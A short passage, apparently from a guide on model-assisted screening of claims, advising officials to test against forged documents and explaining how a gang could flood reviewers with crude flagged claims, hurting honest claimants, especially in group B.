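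The officials need a security test too. Someone who alters a claim to get past the model may also have prepared forged documents in case the alteration fails, so the test cases should include good forgeries.

A gang can also overload the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers have 300 hours a week and the model flags 600 claims, which allows half an hour for each. If a gang adds 600 crude claims that the model also flags, the reviewers must halve the time they spend on each claim or let a backlog grow. Honest people flagged by the model then face a hastier decision or a longer wait, and in this example people in group B are twice as likely to be among them.
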